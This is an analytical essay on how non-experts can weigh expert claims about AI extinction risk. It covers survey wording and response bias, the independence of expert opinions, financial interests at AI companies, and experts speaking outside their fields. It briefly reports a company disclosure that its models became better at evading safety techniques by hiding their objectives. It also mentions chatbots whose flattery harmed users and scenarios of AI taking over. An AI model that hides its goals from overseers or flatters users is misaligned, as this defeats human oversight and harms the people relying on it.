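Goldman describes two ways an expert can learn of a view from someone else and still add evidence for it. The expert may reach the view independently, for example through a different experiment. Or the expert may listen to a colleague's reasons, look for objections the colleague missed, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. Either way, the expert had a real chance of noticing if the colleague was wrong.

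### What AI researchers answered about extinction

People have polled computer scientists about dangerous machines for more than fifty years. In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

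In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey, and 170 replied. The survey asked them to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 18 per cent to an existential catastrophe. The average was 24 per cent among people who had attended conferences on general AI, but 8 per cent among the most cited AI authors and 6 per cent among members of a Greek AI association. Of the conference-goers invited, 65 per cent replied, compared with 29 per cent of the most cited authors and 10 per cent of the Greek association's members. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the overall average depends a good deal on whom they knew.

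AI Impacts, a research group, has since run a series of larger surveys, writing to people who have published at leading AI conferences. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the 2016 survey drew 352 replies, a response rate of 21 per cent, and the 2022 survey about 740, or 17 per cent. For the 2023 survey, the group drew names from six publication venues instead of two. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, or 15 per cent.

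Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives the exact questions and median answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median is the answer with half the responses above it and half below.

| What respondents put a probability on | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | not asked | 5% | 5% |
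| The same result, caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| The same result from AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% |

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports over 1,000 respondents. This appears to be the survey of 1,580 researchers that Scott Alexander cited, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance. If so, the median was at least 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on most of the 2023 questions. These answers are now two years old, and the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

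### How the wording changed the answers

The 10 per cent in the table looks like a mistake in logic. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. But the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as those asked about AI in general. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have been similar. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to picture.

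Wording also affected forecasts of when AI would match people at every job. In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts worded that question differently for two groups of respondents, and their median answers were 77 years apart. Alexander suspects that many respondents had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot, so a slight change in wording could alter it.

Karger and colleagues found a much larger shift in a 2023 experiment. They gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance that lightning kills someone, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those to the ordinary question. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that someone who means a tiny chance but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that researchers who have thought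 a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who have not. These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that 5 per cent is accurate. A person with no estimate might choose 5 because it sounds like "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

The survey questions also cover outcomes other than extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes January 2024 headlines saying that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. But respondents had estimated the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some wrote that they had other disasters in mind. AI Impacts accepts that it is unclear how much of the 5 per cent represents literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

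The researchers also did not agree on 5 per cent. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the plainest version of the question. Their mean answer was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median of 5 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Many researchers answered close to zero, and many answered well above 10 per cent.

The headline about 3 per cent refers to something different. Intelligibberish compares it with researchers' much more frequent concern about nearer-term harms. Someone can worry mainly about those harms and still think extinction has a 5 per cent chance. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. A person could want that because they see a 1 per cent risk of extinction, because they see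 a 50 per cent risk, or because they are worried about unemployment.

### Who answers, and who ignores the invitation

About 85 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried researchers are in general. In an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader proposed writing to a random 4,000 people and paying each $100 to raise the response rate. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who has since joined OpenAI's board, asked how large the bias could plausibly be. Roughly 40 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of something like extinction. He supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, in which case the true share among everyone invited would still be about 18 per cent.

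AI Impacts doubts that the bias is nearly that large. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and it offered payment. Of those who began the survey, 95 per cent finished it, so few people can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Its best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 per cent, and people who have hardly thought about a danger are unlikely to have taken a survey to publicise it.

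This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners produced the result. It also exposes a weakness, because the figure is still 5 per cent among AI experts who know little about whether AI could cause extinction, and whose answers may be first impressions.

Even a large survey can be unrepresentative if few of the people invited take part. According to Tech Brew (2025), a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and concluded that a wide range of views was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". AI Impacts reports that only 4 per cent of the people the team approached took part.

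Self-selection can greatly skew a group's estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a talk at Harvard about the danger, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, their median answer was around 50 per cent, ten times that of the AI researchers AI Impacts had surveyed. The question differed slightly and was asked more than two years later, but much of the gap probably arose because worried people are more likely to attend such a talk.

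### How independent the opinions are

People often choose careers based on what they already believe. Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument for AI catastrophe in their first year. It convinces 100 of them, who all go into AI safety, while the other 900 study something else and never return to the question. Ten years later, all the safety researchers in the group are alarmed and none of the others are. The agreement within each group shows only that the argument once convinced one student in ten.

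Something like this may have happened among AI researchers. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 per cent of those he had written to, and the blog behind the 3 per cent headline also reports his results. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal would give an AI reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. That idea is central to the case for catastrophe, so most of these experts had not rejected the case after studying it. Yet 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which suggests that many of those who agreed also held their opinion at second hand.

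The whole field is self-selected as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, since that optimism is a reason to join the field. This bias could raise or lower survey estimates of extinction risk, because people who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason to fear it than people who expect it to stall, but may also be more hopeful about its benefits.

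Alarmed insiders have further reasons to hold similar views. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work for a handful of competing companies, read the same research and often move from one firm to another, as Jacob Coxon and Anna Wang did. They also endorsed a text someone else had written. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. That is a sensible reason to sign, but it makes the 1,171 signatures partly a joint action, so they cannot count as 1,171 separate assessments of the evidence.

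When one expert speaks publicly, it can prompt others to speak without changing what they believe. Zeteo collected nine warnings within two days of Coxon's resignation and reported that his posts had prompted many others. Evan Hubinger backed him in less than two hours, so he very likely held his view already. Coxon's posts probably changed who was willing to talk far more than what anyone thought. A reader who counted warnings that week would have seen a sharp rise even if no expert had changed their mind.

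People who doubt AI risk copy opinions from others, just as people alarmed by it do. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that a novice may treat experts as independent unless there is some reason not to. Goldman rejects this because people in the same intellectual field are so often influenced by a common third expert, even when they have never influenced each other. Philip Ball's essay against the extinction story quotes Emily Bender, and Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus both emphasized the same early model's blunders. An AI professor who has never read the arguments may dismiss them because respected colleagues do, and a department full of such professors adds about one independent opinion.

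AI Impacts asks experts how much thought they have given to the risk, but their answers don't show whose arguments convinced them, so a layperson can't calculate how much to discount the number of experts on each side. It helps to look for experts whose surroundings don't explain their opinions. Christiano, for example, had long expected developers to make AI safe, but changed his mind in September 2026. A safety researcher who studied the danger for years and concluded that it was small would be just as informative. Social pressure can cause even these changes of mind, so the expert's reasons still matter.

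### What a count can and cannot establish

The 2023 survey rules out the idea that only cranks worry about extinction. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, the 40 per cent of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similar would still come to about 1,100 people, or 6 per cent of all those AI Impacts could reach. A view held by 1,100 published researchers is not a fringe view, even if they copied it from others. AI Impacts makes a similarly modest claim for its work, noting that people used to say nobody in AI was worried, and that the public would have had good reason to relax if that had been true.

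A layperson cannot learn from the same survey whether the risk is 0.05, 5 or 50 per cent. On the only question that AI Impacts asked in all three surveys, the median answer was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over those seven years AI went from failing at simple conversation to passing professional exams. Perhaps the good and bad news about safety happened to balance, but it is at least as likely that many researchers write 5 per cent when they think a disaster is possible and have no way to estimate its probability.

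## Do money and career interests discredit what the builders say?

When researchers at Anthropic warned of extinction in September 2026, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reported that the sale might value the company at close to $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was planning its own sale at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so many of the people giving the warnings could gain or lose a lot of money depending on how the company does. A financial interest like this weakens some statements much more than others, and it makes a few easier to believe.

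### How an interest distorts honest testimony

An interest can distort testimony even when nobody lies. Goldman gives the example of a witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire in civil suits. She may believe everything she says, but her future work depends on testifying strongly for the defence, so she has a reason to dwell on evidence that helps it and to look less hard for evidence that doesn't.

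A financial or career interest can also change how much proof a person demands. Suppose a safety test catches a dangerous AI model half the time. A company that accepts every pass but repeats each failed test once, in case something went wrong with it, will let a dangerous model through 75 per cent of the time instead of 50. This can happen without anyone falsifying a result, and the repeat may seem reasonable to the engineers who order it.

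People whose opinions make a job uncomfortable also tend to leave it or never take it. In his open letter in *Transformer*, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", Yoshua Bengio (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon on his former colleagues, some of whom see a decent chance that everything spirals out of control but have accepted that the race will happen and try to do their own part safely. Anyone who could not accept that would probably have left, as Coxon did, so the people who still speak for a company are mostly those who have found a reason to stay.

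Interests other than money can also bias judgment. Bengio writes that for a long time he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning and says he could not keep it up after ChatGPT came out. Bengio was an outsider who made his career as a university professor, and his attachment to his work made him worry too little. Any AI researcher who loves the work could make the same mistake, wherever they work.

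### What researchers have measured in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how published conclusions vary with who pays. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who in 1999 compared reports on new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations and 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies.

The contrast looks less stark when measured by how many reports avoided an unfavourable conclusion. About 95 per cent of the company-funded reports did, compared with 62 per cent of the others, a ratio of about 1.5. A much larger Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), later found a somewhat smaller effect. Company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about 1.34 times as often as other studies.

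The company-sponsored studies in that review did no worse than the rest on the usual checks of method. The bias probably came in through choices those checks miss, such as which treatment to compare a drug with or how to word the conclusion. Part of the gap may not be bias, since a company can choose to pay for studies of drugs it already expects to do well.

The figure of 1.34 does not apply to AI. A drug company clearly gains when a study favours its drug, but people disagree about whether an AI company gains or loses when the public believes its product could kill everyone.

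### Why the direction of the interest matters

Likelihood ratios show how much that disagreement matters. Suppose a company profits from seeming safe, so it is reluctant to issue warnings. It warns with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.05 = 6. A layperson who had put the chance of danger at 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) should raise it to 40 per cent (odds of 6 to 9) after hearing the warning.

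A reassurance from the same company should barely change the layperson's estimate of the danger, because the company would probably have said the same thing either way. It reassures with probability 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.95 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of about 0.74, so an estimate of 10 per cent falls only to about 8.

Now suppose warnings also help sell the product by making it sound powerful. The company still warns with probability 0.3 if the danger is real, but it now warns with probability 0.2 if there is none. The ratio of these two probabilities falls to 1.5, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 10 per cent to only 14 per cent.

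| | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | 10% after a warning | 10% after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings hurt sales | 0.3 | 0.05 | 40% | 8% |
| Warnings also help sales | 0.3 | 0.2 | 14% | 9% |
| The law requires a warning | 1 | 1 | 10% | cannot happen |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Even in the second row, the warning is still weak evidence of danger. It would be evidence of safety only if companies warned more often when there was no danger than when there was. Someone who thinks the warnings are marketing has reason to mostly ignore them, but not to feel safer because of them.

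### Does talk of extinction sell AI?

Ball thinks technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of very clever men who build things the rest of us cannot understand. He says they imply that AI is so dangerous because it took special genius to make, so warning about the danger is also a way of boasting. Some executives' forecasts could be boasts of this kind. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, recalls Dario Amodei's warning in September that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. An investor could hear that as a description of a very powerful product.

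Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of getting through this alive. Zeteo, which collected both posts, asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so once the share sale had brought in billions. That is a fair question, because Thomas loses no money until somebody takes up his offer.

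A person's history is better evidence. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he says that Evan Hubinger, his former manager, has worked on these dangers for almost a decade, since long before anyone made money from large language models. That money cannot have caused a fear Hubinger already had, although it could still affect how he acts on that fear.

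These replies address the accusation of lying, but Ball suspects that the companies have told the story so successfully that they now believe it themselves. Giving up shares or holding a view for ten years shows sincerity, which Ball can accept. But his own list of people who gave earlier warnings weakens his claim. It includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. None of them had an AI product to sell, so the companies did not invent the extinction story, though they may have spread it.

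In the prospectus it published for potential shareholders in October, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Ortutay counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, Elon Musk's company and a rival in AI. But US law requires companies to tell investors about risks, and cautious lawyers would probably have included a general sentence about extinction anyway, so it is close to the bottom row of the table.

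Anthropic had more freedom in how it presented itself. In a letter to investors, the founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. That makes concern about danger part of the sales pitch. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is worried about extinction, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the full filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as it can.

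Both impressions could be accurate. A company may want investors to see it as the responsible firm in a dangerous industry without wanting them to think its own product could kill them. Anthropic also told investors that safety incidents could bring regulation and damage its reputation, so it evidently expects some bad news about safety to cost it money.

A layperson should look at what a company is warning about. A company has every reason to say "Our next model will be astonishingly capable," because that promotes its product. Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline as a result. That disclosure seems unlikely to attract customers. The law requires companies to list their risks, but a company whose models had no such tendency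 would not have to say that they did.

Coxon has since suggested another motive for executives to sound worried. He told a Stanford audience in November that the companies want to go as fast as possible and give "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees don't leave en masse (Grayson 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If he is right, executives' statements about caution are weak evidence of what they believe. But his explanation works only if many employees really are afraid.

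### Executives, employees with shares, and people who quit

Executives have something to gain from the customers, investors, regulators and recruits they speak to. Nolan writes that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to argue that safety and capability do not conflict, because more powerful models also follow users' intentions better most of the time. That may be true, but anyone with shares to sell would want it to be, so a layperson should wait for outside tests before relying on it.

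Executives have a fairly clear financial interest in moving fast. Benton says competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety, because the losses from falling behind are too great. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. An executive of such a company who says the industry needs to slow down is speaking against a strong interest, though that interest is weaker if the executive expects no rival to agree.

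Employees with shares also benefit when the company does well, but they don't write its advertising, and speaking out may annoy their managers. Samuel Marks has remarked that more senior employees are more concerned. Senior employees usually own more shares, so if owning shares made people calm, they should be the calmest. But some senior staff joined these companies early because they were already afraid, which may explain the pattern Marks describes.

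Some insiders speak against their own financial interest on matters unrelated to safety. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, says that AI companies are tremendously overvalued. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he has $700,000 of equity himself, so he loses money if investors believe him. This makes him more credible on what the companies are worth, but it should not change anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.

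Coxon gave up more than most people who resign. Mills (2026) explains in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested and become his to keep. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those at Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably kept their shares. Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, but he wants governments to limit training to 5 per cent of AI computing, which is unlikely to raise OpenAI's share price. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which someone who simply wanted to damage the company would have left out.

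The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon means what he says, but weaker evidence that he is right, partly because large companies employ so many people. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would quit in alarm in a given year even if AI posed no danger. At a company with 5,000 employees, the chance that at least one of them quits is more than 99 per cent. The public would hear a sincere warning almost every year, whether or not AI was dangerous. A layperson learns more from the share of staff who leave in alarm, and from whether their work put them in a position to know about the danger.

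### What employees were free to say

Insiders' silence can be informative too, but only when they are free to speak. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later led the work on "AI 2027", refused and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the threat to people's shares. The company dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

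The silence of former OpenAI employees was therefore almost no evidence that they were calm, because a person bound by such an agreement is likely to keep quiet whether or not they are alarmed.

Employees have gained some freedom since then. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks. It covers only staff whose job is to deal with serious safety incidents, and only reports to officials or managers, not posts on X. Norms may have changed more than the law. In September 2026, serving employees criticised their own companies under their own names, which few people would have expected in early 2024. But staff usually still have a duty of confidentiality, which makes it harder for them to publish the reasons for their fears than to say they are afraid.

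### Bengio's call to leave

Bengio addressed his letter of 8 October to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admits there are real reasons to stay at the AI companies, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

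Bengio blames pressure on chief executives more than bad character. They have to deal with shareholders, profits and the race they believe they are in. Each company argues that it must win because only it would use the technology morally, and that the United States must build it before China does. Bengio rejects both arguments because he thinks no company and neither country is ready to build such AI safely. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate it in time.

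Benton reports the opposing view from safety researchers he knows, who fear that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. He left anyway, because he thinks a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. Whether to stay or leave depends mostly on where a worried researcher can do the most good, and knowing everyone's financial interests doesn't settle that.

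If many researchers took Bengio's advice, insiders' opinions would become harder to interpret. Suppose 40 researchers in a team of 100 are alarmed, and 30 of those 40 leave. The alarmed share of the team falls from 40 per cent to 14 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. A journalist who polled the team before and after might report that its members were becoming less alarmed.

Bengio has interests of his own. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, and he tells his readers that LawZero and similar groups lack time "and people like you". So the letter is partly a recruitment advertisement. As he points out, LawZero has no shareholders, which removes one source of pressure. But it needs governments to keep believing that the danger is serious and that its approach can work.

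### What outsiders stand to gain

The same test, what a person would lose by saying the opposite, applies to every outsider. Goldman worries about whole research communities that exaggerate their evidence to win funding, which could happen at a university or a nonprofit as easily as at a company. An institute that studies AI catastrophe would struggle to raise money if it said there was little to study. METR depends on people thinking that AI companies need independent checks. Soares and Yudkowsky called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and would be embarrassed to conclude that humanity will probably survive.

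Doubters have reputations to protect too. Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus have both been publicly sceptical for years, and each would lose some standing if he announced that the people he criticised had been right. Marcus and Mowshowitz also write newsletters, and people who subscribe to a newsletter usually liked its earlier issues.

Experts can also favour the solution they sell. Artem Dinaburg, who regards the recent break-ins mainly as security incidents, works for a company that sells security services, though he may well be right.

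People can also question someone's motives instead of answering their argument. At Stanford, Coxon said that David Sacks and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, "only say things that benefit their stock price". Huang does have an interest, since AI companies train their models on Nvidia's chips. But any reason he gives for thinking AI is safe could be sound despite that interest, so someone still has to examine it.

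Goldman notes that rival experts often both have compromising interests, and that a novice can use this evidence only when there is a real difference between the two. On the risk of extinction, people on every side have money, careers or reputations at stake, so their interests do little to show which side is right. Interests are more useful for judging individual statements. Bengio's admission that he fooled himself for years embarrasses him, so it is easy to believe. His statement that he has "never been more confident" of a path to controllable AI helps LawZero recruit, so readers should ask for more evidence before accepting it.

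## Which parts of the AI risk question do insiders know better?

An AI company employee may know more than any outsider about the company's unreleased models, but no more than a newspaper reader about how epidemics spread. The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on both kinds of knowledge. A layperson can break the claim into five questions and ask, for each one, who has the evidence, who finds out when an answer is wrong, and which professions study the subject.

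| Question | Who holds the evidence | Who finds out after a wrong answer | Relevant professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** what can AI systems do now? | The companies, then everyone else once a model is on sale | Anyone who tests the model, often within hours | Machine learning, plus specialists in whatever task the model attempts |
| **Pace:** how fast will they improve? | The companies for the next model, nobody for the 2030s | Anyone who writes down dated forecasts, after months or years | Machine learning, forecasting, the economics of chips and energy |
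| **Control:** can people keep their behaviour within limits? | Mostly the companies, which keep the records of what their models did | Alignment and security teams, but only about present models | Alignment research, computer security |
| **Route:** how would mass harm come about? | Biologists, armed forces, engineers who run power grids | The same people, from smaller disasters | Epidemiology, military studies, engineering |
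| **Response:** what would governments and companies do? | Officials and executives, each about their own institution | Officials and executives, slowly | Political science, law, economics, history |

Feedback matters because people who never learn that they were wrong have little chance to improve. An engineer who thinks a model can repair a piece of software can run the model and check, but someone who thinks governments would shut down a dangerous AI in time may wait decades to find out.

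Insiders have the clearest advantage in judging what models can do, but they lose much of it on the day a model goes on sale. Knowing the next model helps them predict the pace of AI progress over the coming year, but it helps much less with predictions about 2036. Seeing models early doesn't prevent surprises, either. Evan Hubinger, for example, said that recursive self-improvement was moving faster than Anthropic had thought.

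### Experts outside their own field

The idea of epistemic trespassing, which Levy applied to laypeople, comes from Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018). Ballantyne says an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Trespassers have both in one field but pass judgement in another, where they lack the evidence or the skill. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace, then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers found no such effects in their studies, he accused them of fraud and carelessness.

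Pauling's mistake is easy to spot, but trespassing is harder to notice on questions that need evidence or skills from more than one field, which Ballantyne calls hybridized questions. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what caused the mass extinction that killed off the dinosaurs. Whether AI could cause human extinction is also a hybridized question, so almost everyone who answers it confidently is trespassing in at least one field.

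Ballantyne examines three excuses a trespasser can offer. First, the other field may have no relevant evidence, which is why an astronomer can ignore astrology. Second, the trespasser's own field may settle the matter by itself, though it would then be odd that specialists are still arguing. Third, the trespasser's skills may carry over to the new field. Ballantyne expects this third excuse to be among the most common, and he tests it against psychological research. In one study, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number. One child said he answered 36 because adding is the kind of thing you do in problems like this.

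Ballantyne would want to see a track record in the new field before he believed that someone's skills had carried over, just as he would want to hear a classical pianist who claimed to play jazz without having studied it. He thinks experts can still investigate a question outside their field without holding a confident opinion on it, or answer only the part that belongs to their own subject. They can also ask a specialist in the other field to check their answer.

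Asking a specialist only works if the asker and the specialist can understand each other. *Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes two levels of expertise that people often confuse. Contributory expertise is enough to add to a science, while interactional expertise is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the scientists but not to do their work. An American Scientist review of a later book by the pair describes Harry Collins himself as the prototype of an interactional expert. He studied physicists who search for gravitational waves until he could discuss the subject like an expert, though he could not perform the experiments or follow the mathematics.

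Neither level of expertise requires a formal qualification. After fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, government scientists were reluctant to take advice from sheep farmers who knew how sheep and rainwater behaved there. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts, in some respects ahead of the scientists. The two groups failed to combine what they knew because neither could converse in the other's subject, though it would have been enough for one of them to learn. By the same reasoning, a machine-learning researcher who worries about pandemics needs to be able to learn from a virologist but doesn't have to become one.

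Collins and Evans write that on technical questions outside their specialism, scientists have nothing special to offer and belong with the rest of the public. They also observe that scientists just outside a dispute often become certain sooner than those at its centre, because they learn about it from condensed reports that leave out the doubts. Some insiders who spoke in September 2026 fit this pattern, such as Aidan Clark, who was "honestly not sure" whether things were moving too fast. But Jacob Coxon, who had been just as close to the work, sounded much surer.

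### Machine-learning researchers on pandemics and war

In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the journalist Stephen Witt that he feared an AI would engineer a lethal pathogen, "some sort of super-coronavirus", to eliminate humanity (Witt, 2025). Bengio is as well placed as anyone to judge whether AI systems could learn a great deal of biology. But virologists and epidemiologists are better placed to judge whether any disease could kill every human being and how quickly health services would contain it. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, so he probably talks to such people more than most computer scientists do. A reader deciding how much weight to give his fear could look for biologists who have examined the scenario and agree with it.

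Gary Marcus made a similar complaint about insiders in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, the post in which he defended Coxon's credentials. He said the most important part of Coxon's thread was its account of his colleagues' state of mind, which Hubinger soon corroborated by publicly agreeing. Marcus concluded that at least some of the companies really believe in the danger, and that many people in them have found justifications for carrying on.

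Coxon's testimony is therefore good evidence about how a company would respond when a model looks dangerous. That response depends partly on what the company's staff believe and what they have talked themselves into, which no political scientist can observe from outside. The testimony is much weaker evidence about what a government would do.

On how AI could cause human extinction, Marcus sees little reason to think that people at AI companies have "broad expertise about how the world works". Even if a machine is superintelligent, wants to take over and can't be unplugged, someone still has to explain how it would kill everyone, and he says he has never seen anyone from the AI company world do so with any sophistication. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt but finds the part about the killing weak. He adds that people who imagine a war between humans and machines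 seem to know nothing about how wars work.

Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, agreed. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he asks where insiders get their probabilities, since he says most people who fear extinction know very little about the fields through which they expect it to come.

Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on knowledge outside machine learning. Two experts who agree about everything up to the point where humans lose control of AI can still give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of forty, and they could not determine who was right even with perfect knowledge of machine learning.

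Alarmed researchers often answer with a comparison to chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can't say which moves will lead to defeat but can be confident of losing, and people facing a superintelligence would be in the same position. This is Ballantyne's first excuse, that the other field has no relevant evidence, because a superintelligence would find ways to win that no virologist or general has thought of. The argument has some force, because if a machine were that far ahead, a specialist's failure to think of a way would be poor evidence that none existed. But the rules of chess guarantee that the better player has everything needed to win, while a machine in the real world might need factories, laboratories, time and human helpers, and specialists know how hard those are to get. People could also lose control to a machine without everyone dying, so the comparison supports a prediction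 of lost control better than a prediction of extinction.

AI companies also employ biologists and security specialists, so not every insider is a machine-learning researcher. A layperson should consider what someone works on as well as who employs them. An Anthropic biologist who called an engineered pandemic unlikely would know more about that risk than Hubinger does, but less about alignment.

### Psychologists and physicists on machine learning

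Marcus can notice a missing explanation without knowing anything about war. Ballantyne makes a similar point about Socrates, who could expose contradictions in what skilled Athenians said without having their skills. But Marcus also tells his readers that they don't need to worry about this scenario. Confidently dismissing it requires the same knowledge of disease and weapons as confidently endorsing it, and he doesn't claim to have that knowledge.

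Marcus is less of an outsider to machine learning than his original profession suggests. Improve the News' *Gary Marcus* describes him as an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science who in 2014 founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber later acquired. He can certainly discuss the field with its experts and has at least some claim to have contributed to it.

Steven Pinker, also a psychologist, has relevant expertise on whether intelligence is a single quantity, because psychologists have studied that question for more than a century. His expertise is much less useful for predicting which mistakes larger language models will stop making, because that takes a track record in machine learning. The guess about GPT-3 that Alexander attributes to him turned out to be wrong.

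Stephen Hawking warned about AI early on, but by Collins and Evans's standard his work on black holes gave the warning no more weight than any thoughtful citizen's. The same goes for a physicist who calls the danger nonsense. But an engineer or physicist may well know more than the people who train the models about a narrower matter, such as how much electricity a data centre could draw.

### How AI spreads through society

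Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who work outside the companies, have argued that machine-learning expertise is of limited help with the later questions. Their central claim, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), is that a long chain of causes separates a more capable model from its effects on society. Businesses have to adopt the system, workers have to learn to use it, and regulators and courts have to respond. Each stage gives people a chance to change the outcome. Many limits on an AI's power also lie outside it, so the AI could not remove them just by improving its own design.

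Narayanan and Kapoor don't conclude that AI's effects will be mild or easy to predict. Powerful technologies from cars to social media have had social effects that nobody could have worked out from the engineering. In September 2025 they noted that AI had not swung elections, though many people had expected it to, and that most observers had not foreseen the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health.

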